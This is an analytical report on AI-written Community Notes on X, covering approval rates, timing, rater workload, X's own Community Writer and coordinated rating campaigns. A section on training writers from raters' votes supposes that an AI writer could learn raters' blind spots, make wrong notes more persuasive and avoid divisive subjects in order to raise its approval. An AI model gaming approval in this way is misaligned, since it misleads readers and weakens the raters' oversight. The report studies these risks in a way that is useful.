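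However, AI and human writers mostly worked on different posts. X sends AI writers posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose from such a feed, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as Purnell's rate for AI notes. The choice of posts could therefore account for much of the gap, perhaps all of it. Li and Bakker's posts were all in English and came from a shorter period, so the match may be partly luck.

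X's interface lets AI writers submit only notes that call a post misleading, whereas some human notes defend the post and can never appear. Excluding the notes that defend posts, the human rate was about 11%.

Purnell's human group also includes automated accounts that don't use the official interface, such as Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe. If that account kept up its earlier pace and success rate, leaving it out would raise the human rate only from 8.9% to about 9.4%, so counting such accounts as human explains little of the gap.

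Purnell's other main result covers only notes that received a verdict. Of those, X had shown 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. Excluding notes without a verdict is meant to measure quality without penalising notes that too few people rated.

Deleting notes can inflate this measure. Suppose raters would approve 80 of a writer's 100 notes and reject the rest, for a success rate of 80%. If the writer deletes ten of the weak notes before raters reject them, the rate rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. The Community Writer was deleting weak notes by June 2026, but Purnell's study doesn't report how many notes AI writers had deleted by March.

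The measure also leaves out notes that many people rated without agreeing. According to Purnell, 7,040 undecided AI notes had too few ratings. X's algorithm held back the other undecided notes because their support came mostly from one side. The published percentages imply there were roughly 15,500 of these. If they count as reviewed, X showed about 26% of the reviewed AI notes, compared with 88.8% when they are left out.

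Li and Bakker's data support the lower figure. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. There is no sign of a gap of 20 percentage points, though this is an imperfect test of quality because notes get more ratings once X shows them.

The difference affects estimates of how many more notes would be shown if enough people rated them. Purnell applied each AI writer's success rate to its share of the 7,040 notes and projected 6,193 more. A rate of 26% would give about 1,800.

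Success rates also vary widely among AI writers. By Purnell's measure, the seven that wrote the most notes each had a rate above 86%, while two small accounts had rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average. Columbia Journalism Review found similar variation in the first two months, when raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones overall.

### X's comparison with its best human writers

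Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, compared the Community Writer with all human writers, top human writers and other AI writers over 28 days in June 2026. Their figures imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as notes from other writers.

Another comparison of the groups used only "stable" notes, meaning those that had a verdict, had enough ratings for one, or had been deleted by their authors. This removes notes that had too few ratings to pass. The Community Writer had the highest share of notes shown and the lowest share of poor ones. Its lead over other AI writers in the share of notes shown was just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

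Miller and colleagues counted deleted notes as poor, like rejected ones, so the Community Writer couldn't improve its results by deleting its failures. They also estimated what would have happened if every other writer had used the same deletion model. This makes their comparison fairer than the success rate among notes that received a verdict.

The top human writers may even have had an advantage in exposure, because X gives their notes priority when it notifies people that a note needs rating. However, the Community Writer skips unpromising posts and discards most of its own drafts, while even skilled human writers may take on false claims that are unlikely to get a successful note.

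The comparison with other AI writers has the opposite problem. Those writers wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smaller feeds, where more posts deserve a note, while the Community Writer also worked through the larger feeds. Miller and colleagues didn't adjust for the feed or for how much each system cost to run, and they treated all the other AI writers as one group.

The results show that the whole system of choosing posts, writing, filtering and deleting works well by X's standards, including the number of ratings it uses for each note shown. It is still unclear whether the Community Writer would write a better note than a top contributor if both worked on the same randomly chosen post. Miller and colleagues say they are working on a way to compare AI writers directly. A comparison run by people outside X would also help, since the team was evaluating its own product.

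### What raters prefer about AI notes

The reasons that raters tick suggest that sources and tone give AI notes much of their advantage. Li and Bakker compared these reasons for AI and human notes on the same posts:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
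| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The first two rows are shares of helpful and somewhat helpful ratings, and the others are shares of unhelpful and somewhat helpful ratings. The difference for "incorrect" could easily be due to chance, so raters who had objections called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones.

The AI notes were longer, averaging 36 words compared with 27 for human notes, and harder to read. They cited Reuters in 7.7% of cases, compared with 1.6% for human notes, and Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 0.7%. People linked to posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, over four times as often as the AI writer did. The AI notes' sources also scored higher for reliability on average in an index of news sites, but the index covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes.

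These differences explain only part of the preference. When Li and Bakker controlled for length, number of links, reading level and tone, the AI notes' advantage among raters in the middle fell only from 0.104 to 0.088. The quality of the evidence or the choice of what to correct may explain some of the rest.

The advantage was largest on health, at 0.170, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at 0.145. It was smaller on international conflicts (0.074) and close to zero on miscellaneous posts. Li and Bakker suggest their system does best where authoritative sources already exist. The estimates for single subjects are based on much less data than the overall result, so their exact order is uncertain.

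X labels AI notes on the rating form, so some raters may mark them down, or trust them more, because AI wrote them. Neither Purnell's data nor Li and Bakker's can separate the label's effect from the quality of the note. To measure that effect, X would have to show the same note with the label to some randomly chosen raters and without it to others.

### Which delay AI shortens

The studies seem to disagree about speed because they measure different parts of the wait. Purnell timed notes from writing to first verdict. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the notes that received a verdict got it within 15 hours, and one in ten took more than about 45 hours.

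Li and Bakker's AI writer usually came second because, in their test, it couldn't start until enough users had flagged a post. Being able to draft a note in a minute doesn't put a program ahead if it receives the post hours after everyone else.

By June 2026, the Community Writer could get posts much sooner through the XXL feed. On posts where it and at least one other writer had written notes, its note came first 60% of the time. Compared only with other AI writers, it was first on 95% of shared posts. These figures exclude notes their authors had deleted.

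The 60% figure may understate the Community Writer's speed. If people see a good AI note and decide not to write their own, the post never counts as shared, so the comparison omits a case where the Community Writer was faster. Miller and colleagues believe this happens often, because 42% of posts with a shown note had notes only from AI writers. But many of those posts may have had no human note because no contributor came across them. Another 30% had notes only from people, including posts that the AI writers missed or skipped.

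AI shortens the wait for a note to be written when it gets posts early, but rating the note still takes about as long. De and colleagues found that Collaborative Notes take even longer than other notes to reach a verdict.

Writing notes faster would still help. At the rates given earlier, a note written as soon as a post appears and approved six hours later would prevent about a fifth of the post's reposts, compared with roughly a tenth for a note that appears after 15 or 16 hours. To prevent much more than a fifth, X would also have to speed up the ratings.

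### Corrections that nobody needed

AI writers often add notes to posts that raters don't think need them. In Purnell's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was "note not needed", which was included in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes.

Many of the rejected notes were accurate but missed the point. One correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme, although the post was a joke. Another said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. A third gave the precise source of a clip that was obviously entertainment. In each case the AI writer addressed a checkable statement that the poster wasn't asking anyone to believe.

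Purnell also reports that X showed 25.9% of AI notes about satire and jokes, compared with 6.6% of human ones. This difference may not mean that AI recognises satire well, because the study assigned subjects by searching for keywords in the notes. A note containing the words "this comes from a satirical site" would count as being about satire, but one that corrects a joke as if it were serious might not. The AI figure may therefore reflect useful warnings about satire and leave out many of the notes that treated satire as fact.

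AI notes draw a high share of "not needed" complaints partly because they have fewer other faults. Li and Bakker's AI notes received fewer unhelpful ratings than human notes. Multiplying the share of ratings that were unhelpful by the share of those that said the note wasn't needed gives roughly 6% of all ratings for both AI and human notes. In Purnell's data, about 16% of all ratings on AI notes included this complaint, so other AI writers may choose their posts less carefully.

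Raters can also use "not needed" to protect a claim they like. For example, a politician's supporter may tick it on a good correction. The tag therefore reflects political disagreement as well as useful advice that jokes don't need notes, and a developer who trains a system to avoid the tag could also teach it to avoid correcting controversial falsehoods.

Writing fewer notes also has a drawback, because an AI writer then misses some posts where a note could succeed. Li and Bakker instructed their system to skip a post if it was unsure whether a note was needed. People wrote notes on 38.6% of the posts it skipped as not needing one, and X showed a human note on 7.8% of them. Most of the decisions to skip therefore look right by the raters' standard.

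### Missing sources and breaking news

An AI writer may not find the evidence to correct a post, even when the post clearly needs correcting. Among the posts that Li and Bakker's system skipped for lack of evidence, 12.2% later had a human note shown on them. People wrote notes on 94% of the skipped sports posts, perhaps because fans already knew what had happened or where to look. Only 33% of the skipped posts about politics and elections received a human note, which suggests that people also struggled to find evidence for those.

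AI writers also make mistakes about recent events. Columbia Journalism Review found one note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president. Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, so they can treat an old fact as current unless they search for an update. Zesty Walnut Grackle later acknowledged its error about MSNBC's Boston footage in a new note that included a screenshot of the old one.

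A search helps only if someone has already published the answer. In the first hours of a rumour, a model may find mostly repetitions of it.

### The Los Angeles vote-count rumour

All of these difficulties occurred together after the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger, was second in the early count but later fell to third. DiResta, who studies election rumours, reconstructed what happened next.

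On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press updated its automated results feed in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and another challenger, Nithya Raman. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for Pratt's group. Across both steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

Someone took a screenshot during that minute, before Pratt's total changed. Posts on X then claimed that he had received none of 24,000 new votes. One post, which got 4.6 million views, called this "impossible" and said that "doors need to be kicked in". Representative Anna Paulina Luna repeated the claim, Elon Musk boosted accounts making it, and it eventually reached President Trump.

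The evidence against the rumour was public and easy to check. The county published its results, and independent trackers showed Pratt gaining votes in every update. Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles and a Trump appointee, reviewed the county's records and said, "Each candidate received votes in every update." Professional fact-checkers also published articles debunking the rumour.

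DiResta downloaded X's data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total, and X showed none of the notes. Fifty-one notes correctly said that the claim was false, including 13 by AI writers. Eight others argued that it was true, one of them by putting the odds of Pratt's result at "1 in trillions".

X's Collaborative Notes tool repeated the error on the original viral post. Its draft cited NBC News and Wikipedia and said the results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did". Grok, which drafts these notes, had apparently confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed. It hadn't checked why the number was zero, or whether Pratt's votes had appeared a minute later. A note like this can support a false conclusion even if every statement in it has a source.

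Later versions of the draft contained accurate information, but no version won approval. The rating system had kept both the bad AI note and every good one from the public.

Other contributors used Grok differently, citing it in their notes as having confirmed the post. Raters rejected these notes. When users asked Grok directly in the first hours, its answers described the result as anomalous but left open that the data might be incomplete. Its answers rejected the claim only after it could find published corrections.

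An outside tool that tracks notes classed nearly all the accurate notes that failed as having plenty of ratings but no consensus. DiResta concludes that when one side strongly wants to believe a claim, its raters can in effect veto the correction. Another possibility is that the pool of raters was lopsided from the start because people sympathetic to Pratt were more likely to see the posts. DiResta considers this too, but points out that the posts had millions of views and that many people were arguing against them.

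Purnell suggests that AI writers can extend corrections to divisive subjects because X shows more of their political notes than of human writers'. The 13 accurate AI notes on this rumour did no better than the human ones. They are too few, and too closely related, to overturn an average from thousands, but neutral wording and good sources were not enough in this case.

### A bot for the midterm elections

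After the Los Angeles rumour, DiResta built an AI note writer for the November midterms, described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). The system looks for note requests about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts a correction. Several language models select the posts, write the notes and check one another's work. DiResta still approves each note before submitting it to raters, because the system sometimes makes mistakes.

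Even simple questions, such as when polls close or which identification voters need, can be hard for a bot to answer. Election offices publish the answers, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Officials also respond to rumours in posts on Facebook or X, which people can read but DiResta's bot often can't. Some of the accounts spreading the rumours earn money from their posts, while DiResta would have to pay for the bot to read posts on X.

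The bot therefore often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already said in public. This brings back part of the delay that AI was supposed to remove, and it makes the note depend on the professional reporting that crowd notes are sometimes expected to replace. Purnell likewise found that AI writers relied heavily on Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

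Rumours about something that has just happened are harder still. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, someone has to find out where it was filmed and ask what the worker was doing. On election day, the officials who know are busy running the election. An AI writer generally can't make these enquiries, and it can't safely assume the rumour is false, because some rumours turn out to be true.

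One remedy is to publish reliable, machine-readable explanations faster. During the 2020 election, CISA, the federal agency that works with election officials on security, ran a Rumor Control website that quickly answered viral claims, such as the claim that marker pens had spoiled ballots. A similar site would give both AI and human writers something to cite within hours. Raters would still have to accept the notes that cite it, and DiResta found that they don't always accept a note even when it is accurate and neutrally worded.

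## When AI writes most of the notes: rater time, approval and ownership

X shows almost twice as many notes as it did before AI writers arrived, and AI writers use fewer ratings per shown note than people do. But the supply of ratings has barely grown, and X seems to show fewer human-written notes than before. Most AI-written notes come from accounts that X runs.

### How ratings limit the number of shown notes

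A note needs about ten ratings before X can show it, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Software can easily write more notes, but every note needs ratings from the same pool of volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 605,000 people had rated at least one note in the past month and about 40,000 had written one.

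Suppose volunteers give one million ratings, spread evenly across all notes, and 10% of notes would win approval if they got at least ten ratings each. With 50,000 notes, each gets 20 ratings and X shows 5,000 notes. With 200,000 notes, each gets only five ratings, so X can show almost none of the 20,000 that would win approval with enough ratings.

The outcome changes if software filters the notes first or sends ratings to the most promising ones:

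| How the million ratings are used | Ratings per note | Notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 notes, spread evenly | 20 | 5,000 |
| 200,000 notes, spread evenly | 5 | Almost none |
| 50,000 picked at random from the 200,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 picked by a filter that keeps 60% of the good notes | 20 | 12,000 |
| Three ratings for all 200,000, then ten more for the best 40,000 | 3 or 13 | 10,000, if half the good notes are in the 40,000 |

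The same million ratings can therefore produce almost no shown notes or 12,000. But even the successful filter hides 8,000 good notes from raters.

Real ratings are spread much less evenly across notes. In data from February to early May 2026, De and colleagues found that the median human note had 23 raters and the median AI note had 12, but the means were 75.6 and 33.1. A typical AI note therefore had barely enough raters to pass, while notes on popular posts had far more than they needed.

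More ratings wouldn't get every undecided note approved. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors may choose not to rate a note they don't find helpful, so a shortage of ratings can reflect mild disapproval.

Overload has not yet increased the share of notes without a verdict. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts that share at 88% and says it has been fairly stable for three years. But ratings per note fell by about a third between late 2025 and early 2026. And because the total number of notes is growing, a stable share still means more undecided notes.

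### Whether AI writers save raters' time

Purnell divided all the ratings that notes received by the number of notes X showed. AI writers used 304 ratings per shown note and human writers used 908. The difference is threefold because X showed about twice as large a share of the AI notes, and because the average AI note drew about 55 ratings, compared with 81 for a human note.

Miller and colleagues found a similar gap in June 2026. The Community Writer's notes made up 52% of shown notes but received only 22% of all ratings, so other notes received almost four times as many ratings per shown note. This is mostly because the Community Writer's notes received only about 40% as many ratings each, which deleting weak notes early would partly explain. They were also about 1.6 times as likely to be shown.

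Neither comparison measures how many ratings it takes to approve a note. A note keeps collecting ratings after X shows it, and one on a controversial post may collect hundreds. Human writers often choose such posts, which raises their rating totals regardless of the notes' quality. AI notes may also draw fewer ratings because they arrive later. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, the AI notes usually arrived second and drew fewer than half as many ratings as the human ones.

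Purnell's human total also includes notes that defend a post, and X can never show those notes. If they received a proportional share of ratings, excluding them would lower the human figure from 908 to about 750.

The Community Writer has a smaller advantage over top human writers. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X showed, compared with 17% for top writers. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers enjoy rating notes that succeed and may therefore stay longer, but they don't test this.

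Rating an AI note may also take longer because there is more to read. In Purnell's data, the median AI note had 363 characters including links, compared with 245 for human notes, and AI notes cited an average of 2.2 links, compared with 1.4. But rating an AI note would have to take three times as long as rating a human note to cancel the advantage in Purnell's figures, so AI writers probably save rater time overall.

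Purnell estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes, at 1.5 minutes per rating. About 6,900 of those hours went to ratings that marked the note as unnecessary. Volunteers spent only about 1,000 hours, or 2% of the total, on rejected notes, compared with about 3% for human notes. AI writers' lower rejection rate therefore explains little of the time they save.

The estimated savings in money are less convincing. Purnell values the AI writers' work at $577,000 to $3.4 million, assuming that a professional would need 20 minutes to two hours per note at $55.11 an hour. That range appears to count all 31,464 AI notes, although X showed only 5,673. Counting only the shown notes gives roughly $104,000 to $625,000. Volunteers also spent time rating the AI notes, which professional fact-checks don't require. At Purnell's rate of $15 an hour, that time was worth $646,500.

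### Sending ratings where they help most

Purnell proposes that X direct raters towards notes by writers whose earlier notes usually succeeded. X already does some of this by giving top human writers priority in its notifications. Going further would probably produce more shown notes, but new writers need ratings to build a record, so the policy could keep them out. It would also favour the Community Writer, which already has the most shown notes.

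Another way to save ratings is to reuse approved notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest that software could adapt them to other posts that repeat the same claim. They leave open whether people should be able to reject a note's use on a particular post without voting against the note itself, which could help when a correct note is attached to a post that doesn't need it.

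Purnell also suggests adding several AI models as raters. The models would represent different political views, and each of their votes would count less than a person's. This would relieve the shortage, but the models would predict agreement between people instead of measuring it.

Asking volunteers to do more than vote can narrow the group that takes part. De and colleagues found that people who rated Collaborative Notes, where Grok revises drafts in response to suggestions, had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. These raters were more politically polarised, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes. Purnell proposes badges, better statistics or free subscriptions to attract more raters, but warns that material rewards carry the greatest risk of gaming.

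### Whether AI adds to human work or replaces it

X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it allowed AI writers, so at least some AI notes added to the total rather than replacing human ones.

Even so, X shows at least 16% fewer human-written notes than it did a year earlier. DiResta found that six accounts running the Community Writer wrote 55% of the notes X showed in September. For every 100 notes X showed a year earlier, it now shows 186. Those six accounts write about 102 of them, and everyone else, including other AI writers, writes the remaining 84.

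People don't seem to be writing much less. Purnell counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month up to March 2026, with no sign of a decline as AI output grew. But AI writers produced only 12.7% of notes that March, so this was an early test. Combining their later output with Purnell's data gives a rough picture of what followed:

| | Human writers, September 2025 to March 2026 | Everyone except the Community Writer, June 2026 |
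|---|---|---|
| Notes written per month | 54,000–70,000 | About 62,000 |
| Notes shown per day | About 170 | About 120 |

The June estimates come from Miller and colleagues' totals and include some notes written by outside developers' AI. They suggest that people kept writing notes but X showed a smaller share of them. AI writers may be covering the easier posts, or their notes may be drawing raters' attention away from human-written ones. However, the share of all notes that X shows had been falling since May 2024, before AI writers arrived.

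In June, 42% of posts with a shown note had only AI notes, but nobody knows how many of those posts people would otherwise have written notes for. X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts for a few hours and counting how many human notes appear.

Another 30% had only human notes, which often do well on fast-changing stories and subjects that require nuance, according to Miller and colleagues.

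Indicator describes the change as AI replacing human writers, and says the languages and topics AI writers cover depend on how their developers set them up. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number shown. That growth shows that raters approve many AI notes, but not that users prefer a programme in which people write a minority of the shown notes.

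Human writers were already leaving before AI notes became common. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. The share fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. AI still wrote only a small share of notes when the last group's year ended, so it can't explain most of this decline.

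AI could still speed up the loss of human writers if they leave because X doesn't show their notes. In 2025, Indicator cited an early version of the study by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues and reported that having a first note shown made people 5% more likely to write another. The revised version, with data to June 2026, compares new writers whose first notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes scored just below it. It estimates that having the note shown raised the chance of writing again by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be zero or quite large.

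In May 2025, a fault briefly stopped X from displaying any notes, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Some of those who kept contributing may not have known that the notes were missing, but many people evidently contribute for reasons other than seeing their notes under posts.

Other volunteer sites have had mixed experiences with AI. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of contributions to online public goods, cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. Community Notes may be more like Stack Overflow, because its contributors use pseudonyms and mostly judge one another's notes by voting.

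AI can also help people write notes instead of writing for them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 800 people in which a language model gave participants counterarguments to their drafts. Those who received counterarguments were more likely to produce better notes. This approach keeps a person as the author, though it wouldn't match an automated writer's output.

### Training writers on past approval

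Li and colleagues, who include several members of X's Community Notes team, argued in 2025 for the present system, in which people and language models write notes but only people rate them. They think trust in notes comes from who evaluates them, so AI can draft notes without weakening that trust as long as a diverse group of people decides which notes to show.

The evidence for that premise is mixed. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, explaining the error raised trust, while attributing a warning to the community instead of experts did not. Participants were not told that AI had written a note, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to knowing that.

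Li and colleagues also proposed using raters' votes to train the writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It has three steps:

1. A model learns from past votes to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note.
2. The system combines those predictions into an expected note score.
3. Training adjusts the language model so that it writes notes with higher expected scores.

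A draft likely to please one side and annoy the other would earn a lower reward than one both sides would accept. Votes on the new notes then provide data for another round.

Optimising for predicted approval seems to increase real approval. Supernotes, an earlier system, wrote many candidate notes and chose among them by predicting how a simulated jury with varied views would vote. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors found the chosen notes significantly more helpful than the best human notes. X has since trained CN Grok, its specialised note-writing model, and several of the Community Writer's filters on past notes and votes.

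But a writer trained this way learns raters' blind spots along with their good judgement. Suppose it drafts 1,000 notes, 900 accurate and 100 wrong, and raters approve 30% of the accurate notes and 10% of the wrong ones. X shows 280 notes, of which 3.6% are wrong. If training makes all the notes more persuasive, approval might rise to 36% for accurate notes and 20% for wrong ones. X then shows 344 notes, of which 5.8% are wrong. The writer has improved by X's usual measures, although a larger share of its shown notes are wrong.

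Li and colleagues list this danger first among their risks. They warn that a capable model could also assemble a convincing set of sources for a false claim, making the error harder for raters to spot. There is no good measure yet of how often this happens. Raters call AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, but they would rarely object to a note that had deceived them. Measuring the problem would require independent checks of a random sample of shown AI notes, like the earlier medical review of vaccine notes.

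To help raters catch errors, Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another defend it. Raters could then check specific objections instead of starting from scratch. This might expose invented evidence, but both models could still miss the same mistake.

Approval also influences which posts a writer attempts. If correct notes about elections often fail to win approval, the Community Writer's Notable Post Model can learn to avoid election posts. Fewer attempts then produce fewer successes to learn from, unless other writers cover those posts. X's quota rules add to the incentive to avoid divisive claims, because a writer that addresses them will usually have a lower hit rate and may be allowed fewer notes.

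This saves ratings, since raters would probably have blocked many of those notes anyway. But a rise in the overall success rate may then come partly from avoiding important subjects. Outsiders could check for this by comparing success rates within each subject and counting the false posts that the writer skipped.

Li and colleagues next list the loss of human writers and then sameness, meaning that AI notes settle into one bland, inoffensive style. There is no direct evidence of sameness in notes, but experiments on other writing support the concern. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style. Their edits made the texts more varied, but still less varied than texts people had written alone. Each person's edited text was also more similar to other people's edited texts than to that person's own unaided writing.

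An assistant that drafts notes for people to edit would therefore not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues propose rewarding models for new styles and framings of the evidence, as well as for high predicted scores. A uniform style may not matter much if readers mainly want a clear correction. Shared sources and assumptions would matter more, because one mistaken assumption could affect thousands of notes.

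The last risk they name is rater overload, which they hoped AI writers could limit by choosing posts carefully. The Community Writer's filters follow that advice, and it uses few ratings, which suggests the filters help. But other writers don't have to filter as strictly, and the number of notes has still grown much faster than the number of ratings.

### Who runs the AI writers

Authorship of the notes X shows became concentrated within a few months:

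| Period | Writers | Share of shown notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | The Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
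| September 2026 | Six Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

A small group of people already wrote many of the successful notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the top 1% of authors since 2024 had written 36% of these notes. With about 40,000 people writing in a typical month, 1% is still hundreds of authors, a much broader source than six accounts with one operator.

For months, outsiders misjudged who that operator was. Indicator wrote in May that power over notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Purnell acknowledged that the operators' identities were unknown, but described the most productive AI writers as small-scale developers and used this to argue against state laws that would burden them. Miller and colleagues' paper, published around the start of October, showed that the largest AI writer was X's own. According to DiResta, the Community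 Writer's accounts produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

Raters could see that AI had written these notes, because X labels them. The label doesn't show who runs the AI, so most raters probably didn't know that they were often judging notes from X's own AI.

### Whether raters still decide

X's main defence is that people still choose which notes appear. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, must meet the same admission and quota rules, and has no private access to information for writing notes. X scores the writer's notes with the same published algorithm it uses for other notes. It has also released the writer's code, including the prompts and a list of the accounts the writer has used.

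These are substantial safeguards. If X's software writes a slanted note, raters on either side can stop it. Anyone can use the public data to see which posts the Community Writer covers and check, for example, whether it treats posts by X's owner differently from similar posts by others. A platform that wrote and displayed its own corrections without a vote would be much harder to hold to account.

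DiResta objects that X created the programme to give users power over corrections and has now taken much of that power back. X owns the platform, supplies the feeds of candidate posts, sets the rules for other writers, and runs the models that draft and filter most of the AI notes. Raters can veto a note at the end, but by then X's software has made many of the choices.

In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X showed about 3,600. Software discarded five out of every six drafts before any volunteer could vote. Raters can't approve a draft they never see, although many of the discarded drafts were surely poor, and the filters learn from what raters liked before. The raters' veto also can't produce a note on a post that the software skipped, so another contributor has to write it.

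Even if X and outside developers follow the same rules, their costs differ. DiResta notes that X can run its own models and read its own posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for Grok or for access to X's data. That access matters because posts on X are among the most cited sources in notes. The Community Writer drafted about 67 notes for each one shown. If a draft cost an outside developer ten cents, matching the Community Writer's June output would cost $24,000 a month.

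The share of shown notes that come from X's Community Writer depends heavily on how many notes it can write. DiResta calculates that X shows about 9% of the Community Writer's notes when deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out notes with too few ratings, gives the Community Writer a modest lead over other AI writers. On either measure, better notes alone don't explain X's dominance.

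This also makes the programme depend on X's willingness to keep paying for it. If X switched off the Community Writer, the programme would lose the source of more than half of its shown notes, and other AI writers currently produce too little to replace it. Purnell suggests rewarding or requiring openness from AI writers so that others can take over if one stops. X has already published most of what a successor would need, but the successor would still have to find a substitute for CN Grok and the money to run the system.

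## Coordinated and automated voting on notes

Raters' power to veto a note protects readers only if the votes come from people judging the note. For someone trying to manipulate the votes, hiding a good note is easier than promoting a bad one. Five accounts seem to have helped hide notes during a British election, while the best evidence on promoting bad notes comes from simulations on old data. X has added several defences, but most can only hold a note back, so they do more to stop bad notes than to rescue good ones.

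Hiding a note is easier than promoting one, because a note needs support from both sides and either side can block it. An attacker doesn't need raters to reject the note, because X also hides undecided notes. To promote a note that only one side likes, an attacker needs approval that seems to come from the other side.

In the earlier worked example, with raters at +0.5 and −0.5 on the viewpoint line, extra approvals from people at +0.5 do nothing for a note that only their side likes. But a note approved by eight out of ten raters on each side scores 0.60 before penalties. If five more people at +0.5 rate it unhelpful, its score drops to 0.47, not far above the 0.40 it needs.

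### Simulated campaigns to hide notes

Researchers can't tell from real ratings who voted honestly, so Truong and colleagues also used their simulated notes and raters to study sabotage. In their main simulation, 10,750 raters cast about 1.84 million ratings on 20,000 notes. The ratings were spread as unevenly as on X and had the same mix of helpful and unhelpful votes.

Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm missed many of the notes that deserved to be shown, and it missed more than 80% of them when raters differed widely in leniency. With no polarisation, it missed 30% to 40% according to the paper's discussion section, slightly less than in the results section, and a similar share of the notes it showed were undeserving. Most of these undeserving notes must have fallen only slightly short, because the notes the algorithm showed were on average about 1% less helpful than the ones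 it should have shown.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who vote down notes they can tell are helpful. These raters don't coordinate or take a political side. When about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, the algorithm stopped showing any deserving notes. The same happened when more than 20% of raters did it about 70% of the time. The 12% figure is approximate because the team ran each combination only once.

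At that point, every note the algorithm showed was unhelpful. Bad raters barely changed the share of unhelpful notes that got through, but helpful notes no longer got through at all.

The sudden collapse comes from X's filter, which screens out raters who often disagree with the notes' eventual verdicts. While bad raters are rare, their votes don't match the verdicts, and the filter catches most of those who misbehave consistently. Once they make up about 12% of raters, their votes change the verdicts to match, so the filter no longer catches them.

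A campaign against one side's notes needed more people. When about 20% of raters voted down only the helpful notes that leaned one way, the share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm showed fell from 20% to about 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. Hiding 90% of the targeted side's deserving notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, and took the fewest when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

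Such a one-sided drop could alert X to a campaign. But X would need an independent way to tell which side a note favours, because the algorithm's own estimates of that become less accurate during the attack.

Truong and colleagues describe only one safeguard, the filter on unreliable raters. Their analysis leaves out X's detection of raters who act together, its recalculation of scores without the most active raters, its minimum number of approvals from each side, its checks on the reasons that raters tick, and a newer check against ratings that X itself requested. Detecting raters who act together could weaken a coordinated campaign to hide notes. The other safeguards mainly stop doubtful notes from appearing, so adding them to the simulation wouldn't necessarily keep many good notes from being hidden.

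About 605,000 people rated notes in a typical recent month, so disabling the whole system would mean recruiting roughly 73,000 accounts, or 12%. The simulation spread bad raters at random across all notes, but a real campaign can concentrate on a few.

### Campaigns on X

Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK general election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also wrote competing notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

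An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets lost their helpful status. Indicator suggests nobody had previously documented an organised attempt to manipulate notes for political ends. It couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and neither X nor the two main parties' press offices answered its questions.

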